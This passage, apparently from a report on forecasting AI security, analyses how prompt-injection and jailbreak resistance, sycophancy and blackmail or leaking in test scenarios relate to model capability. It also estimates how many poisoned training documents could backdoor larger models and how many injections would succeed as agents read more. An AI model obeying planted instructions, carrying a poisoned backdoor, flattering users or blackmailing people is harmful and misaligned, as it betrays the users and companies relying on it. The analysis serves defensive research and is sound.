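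These forecasts cover further use of the same model by the same kind of user. The researchers did not test adaptive attackers, who study a model's replies and soon send queries unlike those in the test. Results for one model also don't carry over to the next release, which needs its own test and fit.

When models from two generations both score zero on a saturated injection test, their elicitation probabilities may still show that one is much closer to failing. A developer can often calculate these probabilities directly from the model, but an outsider usually has to repeat each attack many times. Even 500 repeats can't reliably detect a success rate much below 0.2%.

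### Predicting security from general ability

If security rose reliably with general ability, we could forecast security by forecasting ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, put every test on the same scale, and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used its value for each model as that model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the score on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. In the table,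 a positive figure means that more capable models tended to be safer.

| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Answering questions written to fool older models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Doing language tasks despite typos and rewording | 0.66 |
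| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks found with gradients | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by a model | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The benchmarks that tracked capability mostly test whether a model knows or understands something. AdvGLUE, for example, adds attacks to language tasks that had a correlation of 0.62 with capability even without the attacks, so its score probably reflects skill at the tasks more than resistance to attack. Jailbreak resistance correlated only weakly with capability, and the correlation was negative. The study did not cover backdoors or prompt injection.

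Sycophancy did not rise steadily in later releases, although someone forecasting from these results in 2024 would have predicted that it would. It rose and partly fell again across three Gemini generations, and a comparison of 54 models from eight companies found no clear change since 2024.

A newer analysis includes agents and prompt injection. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 through several safety tests and measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They later added 19 models to the blackmail and leaking comparison and 20 to the jailbreak comparison.

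| Outcome | Correlation with capability, original models | After adding newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | 0.60 | Not repeated |
| Not blackmailing or leaking in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Capability was a much better predictor of whether a model could do the job than of either kind of safety. Its correlations with both kinds of safety moved in a hopeful direction when the researchers added models, but the changes could be due to chance.

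For injection, the paper lists scores for 18 models on InjecAgent, the early test with planted instructions in tool output. These scores have a rank correlation of about 0.29 with the listed GPQA scores. The human injection competition found a relationship of similar strength, with a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and scores on a version of GPQA. Both results hint that more capable models are slightly more resistant to injection, but each could easily be chance.

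Such a forecast would be poor for individual models. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B have almost the same GPQA score, 50.0 and 49.1, yet Llama resisted 31% of the injections and Qwen 92%. InjecAgent leaves out replies it can't parse, which makes some scores less reliable, but a gap that size is hard to dismiss. Wang and colleagues also found that, once they adjusted for capability, a model's developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in safety in the blackmail test and more than half in the jailbreak test.

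The same study shows that correlations based on a few models are unreliable, so a system card that compares three models can't establish a general pattern. Among the first seven models, those that refused harmful tasks more often tended to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. In random draws of seven models from the 18, a quarter gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

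### Extending experiments to larger models

Controlled experiments can show that size or training caused a change, which correlations between finished products cannot. They are limited as forecasts because the models tested are much smaller than the ones people use. Chen and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 is at least a hundred times larger than their 27-billion-parameter model. If so, it has at least 2.7 trillion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest model in the main pretraining study of poisoned documents. The largest model in that study was only 22 times the size of the smallest.

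A simple calculation shows how much could go wrong over that distance. In the study, 100 poisoned documents failed at every size and 250 worked at every size, so the true threshold could have drifted from 100 to 250, or from 250 to 100, without anyone noticing. Suppose the number needed, $m$, follows a power law in the number of parameters, $N$:

$$m\propto N^{\gamma}.$$

A 2.5-fold rise over a 22-fold range gives

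$$\gamma=\frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 22}\approx 0.3.$$

Over another 200-fold increase in size, that drift would multiply the threshold by about five, to around 1,200 documents. With the opposite drift, the threshold would fall to about 20. The forecast is uncertain by a factor of 60, but it is still useful because attackers would need more than a million documents if they had to match their share of the smallest model's data. A small number of documents would be enough even if the estimated trend is far off, provided that the law doesn't change and the behaviour is as simple as the one in the study.

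Other forecasts are less reliable. In Howe's experiments with adversarial training, the compute attackers needed rose more slowly than the compute defenders used, but larger models started with a bigger advantage. Predicting whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage at 200 times the size means extending both trends, and a small error in either could change the prediction. Forecasts also depend on the task, since more data on spam classifiers would not show how an agent will treat a plausible email.

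### Trends that one release can reverse

The trends most likely to continue are those that come from how models learn. Models will probably keep getting better at learning from whatever is in their context window, because customers pay for that ability. They will probably also remain able to learn a rare behaviour from a few examples, because developers want models that learn efficiently. Developers can teach a model when not to use these abilities and can check training data for poison, but they have little reason to remove the abilities. The direction of these trends is therefore easier to forecast than how much harm attackers will do with the abilities.

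Resistance to prompt injection and to sycophancy depends much more on what the developer does. In one adaptive test, Chen and colleagues found that their small model was about as secure as GPT-5.5, because good defensive training had made up for its smaller size.

A trend that depends on the developer's effort can reverse in a single release because a new model does not automatically keep its predecessor's defences. The developer has to train them again, usually alongside new abilities and rewards that may weaken them. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and the in-context weakness that reappeared in GPT-5.4 were both sudden reversals. Improvement can be just as abrupt, as it was between Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash.

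Large reversals may well become rarer. Injection now worries business customers, and developers test for it before release, so they should notice if a new model does much worse on those tests. But this protects only the settings that developers test and care about. Mythos 5's large gains over Opus 4.8 in coding barely extended to browsing, so a model can be strong where its developer has worked on security and weak elsewhere. When a company starts using agents for something new, the trend from older uses may not continue.

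### When agents read more

Even a correct forecast of a model's resistance doesn't show how many attacks will succeed. Suppose that in a year an agent reads $V$ documents from untrusted sources, that a share $f$ of them contain an injection, and that each injection succeeds with probability $p$. The expected number of successes is

$$V\,f\,p.$$

If the next generation cuts $p$ to a tenth but its agents read a hundred times as much, the expected number of successful attacks rises tenfold. The figures in the table are invented.

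| Scenario | Untrusted documents per year | Share with an injection | Success per injection | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| New agent, ten times as much reading | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| New agent, a hundred times as much reading | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| The same, with three times as many attacks | 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3 |
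| The same, with better attackers instead | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 |

The tenfold rise assumes that the share of hostile documents stays the same and that the tenfold improvement holds against the attacks people will actually send. The last two rows show what happens if either assumption fails. A hundredfold rise in reading is a scenario, not a prediction, but Chen and colleagues mention an agent that has already worked for seven hours in a codebase of 12.5 million lines.

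The expected number of successful attacks doesn't depend on whether the attacks are independent, but the chance of at least one success does. With independent attacks, that chance rises from about 10% a year for the old agent to 63% for the new one in the third row. If attackers mostly copy one another, successes will come in clusters, so many agents will go a year without a successful attack and some will fail repeatedly.

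The calculation also treats every successful injection as equally bad, but the harm to a victim depends on what the agent can do once it has been misled. Companies can limit that without a better model. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email then couldn't use any tools that the company wouldn't give a stranger. In the table's third row, a restriction that made nine in ten successful injections harmless would bring the number of harmful ones back to 0.1.

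### Whether prompt injection will be solved

Most people who have published forecasts expect prompt injection to become rarer but not disappear. David C argued in December 2025 that it may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, because a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He also warned of a wave of breaches. SQL injection was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases, and better defaults came only after a decade of leaks. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, much as they once added databases to websites.

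OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company still expects to make attacks increasingly difficult and expensive, partly because its own automated attacker can read the target's hidden reasoning and outsiders can't. This should help OpenAI find weaknesses before they do. But the post acknowledges that automated attackers improve as the underlying models do.

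OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes the most optimistic technical prediction. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would, though using one won't always be feasible or affordable. The paper also reports that as models stopped obeying crude commands, attackers began to write messages more like a con artist's. One such attack from 2025 worked in half of the tests. OpenAI therefore recommends the kind of limits that companies already place on people. For example, a cap on refunds limits the damage when a customer-service worker is talked into giving an undeserved one.

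Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Claude Opus 4.5, but said it was aiming for agents that could do valuable work without significant risk of injection. By July 2026, some observers thought the company might be close to that goal for browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited Anthropic's browsing test, in which no attack succeeded once the company switched on its safeguards outside the model. In August, an independent researcher got past the same kind of protection in Claude Code, a different product, so the problem was at best solved for browsing and for the attacks in that test.

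Independent experts have mostly been more cautious. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026). Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks developers' training has made attacks much harder. But even after 6,000 attempts on one system failed, he advises against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage. His caution is reasonable, because if the true success rate were 0.05%, there would still be a 5% chance that 6,000 independent attempts would all fail. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 such attacks a year would fail about once every two years, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

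The firmest view of the limit, from the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, is that injection is impossible to prevent in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the paper behind the claim of impossibility is about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is fair, since the argument from architecture applies to models that read everything as one stream of tokens and wouldn't cover a successor that worked differently.

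Pessimists and optimists about prompt injection disagree less than headlines suggest, because they mean different things by "solved". Pessimists mean a guarantee that no injection can work, which nobody is forecasting for current designs, while optimists mean a risk low enough to accept, as companies accept that employees sometimes fall for scams. None of these statements gives a date or a success rate, so it will be hard to tell later who was right.
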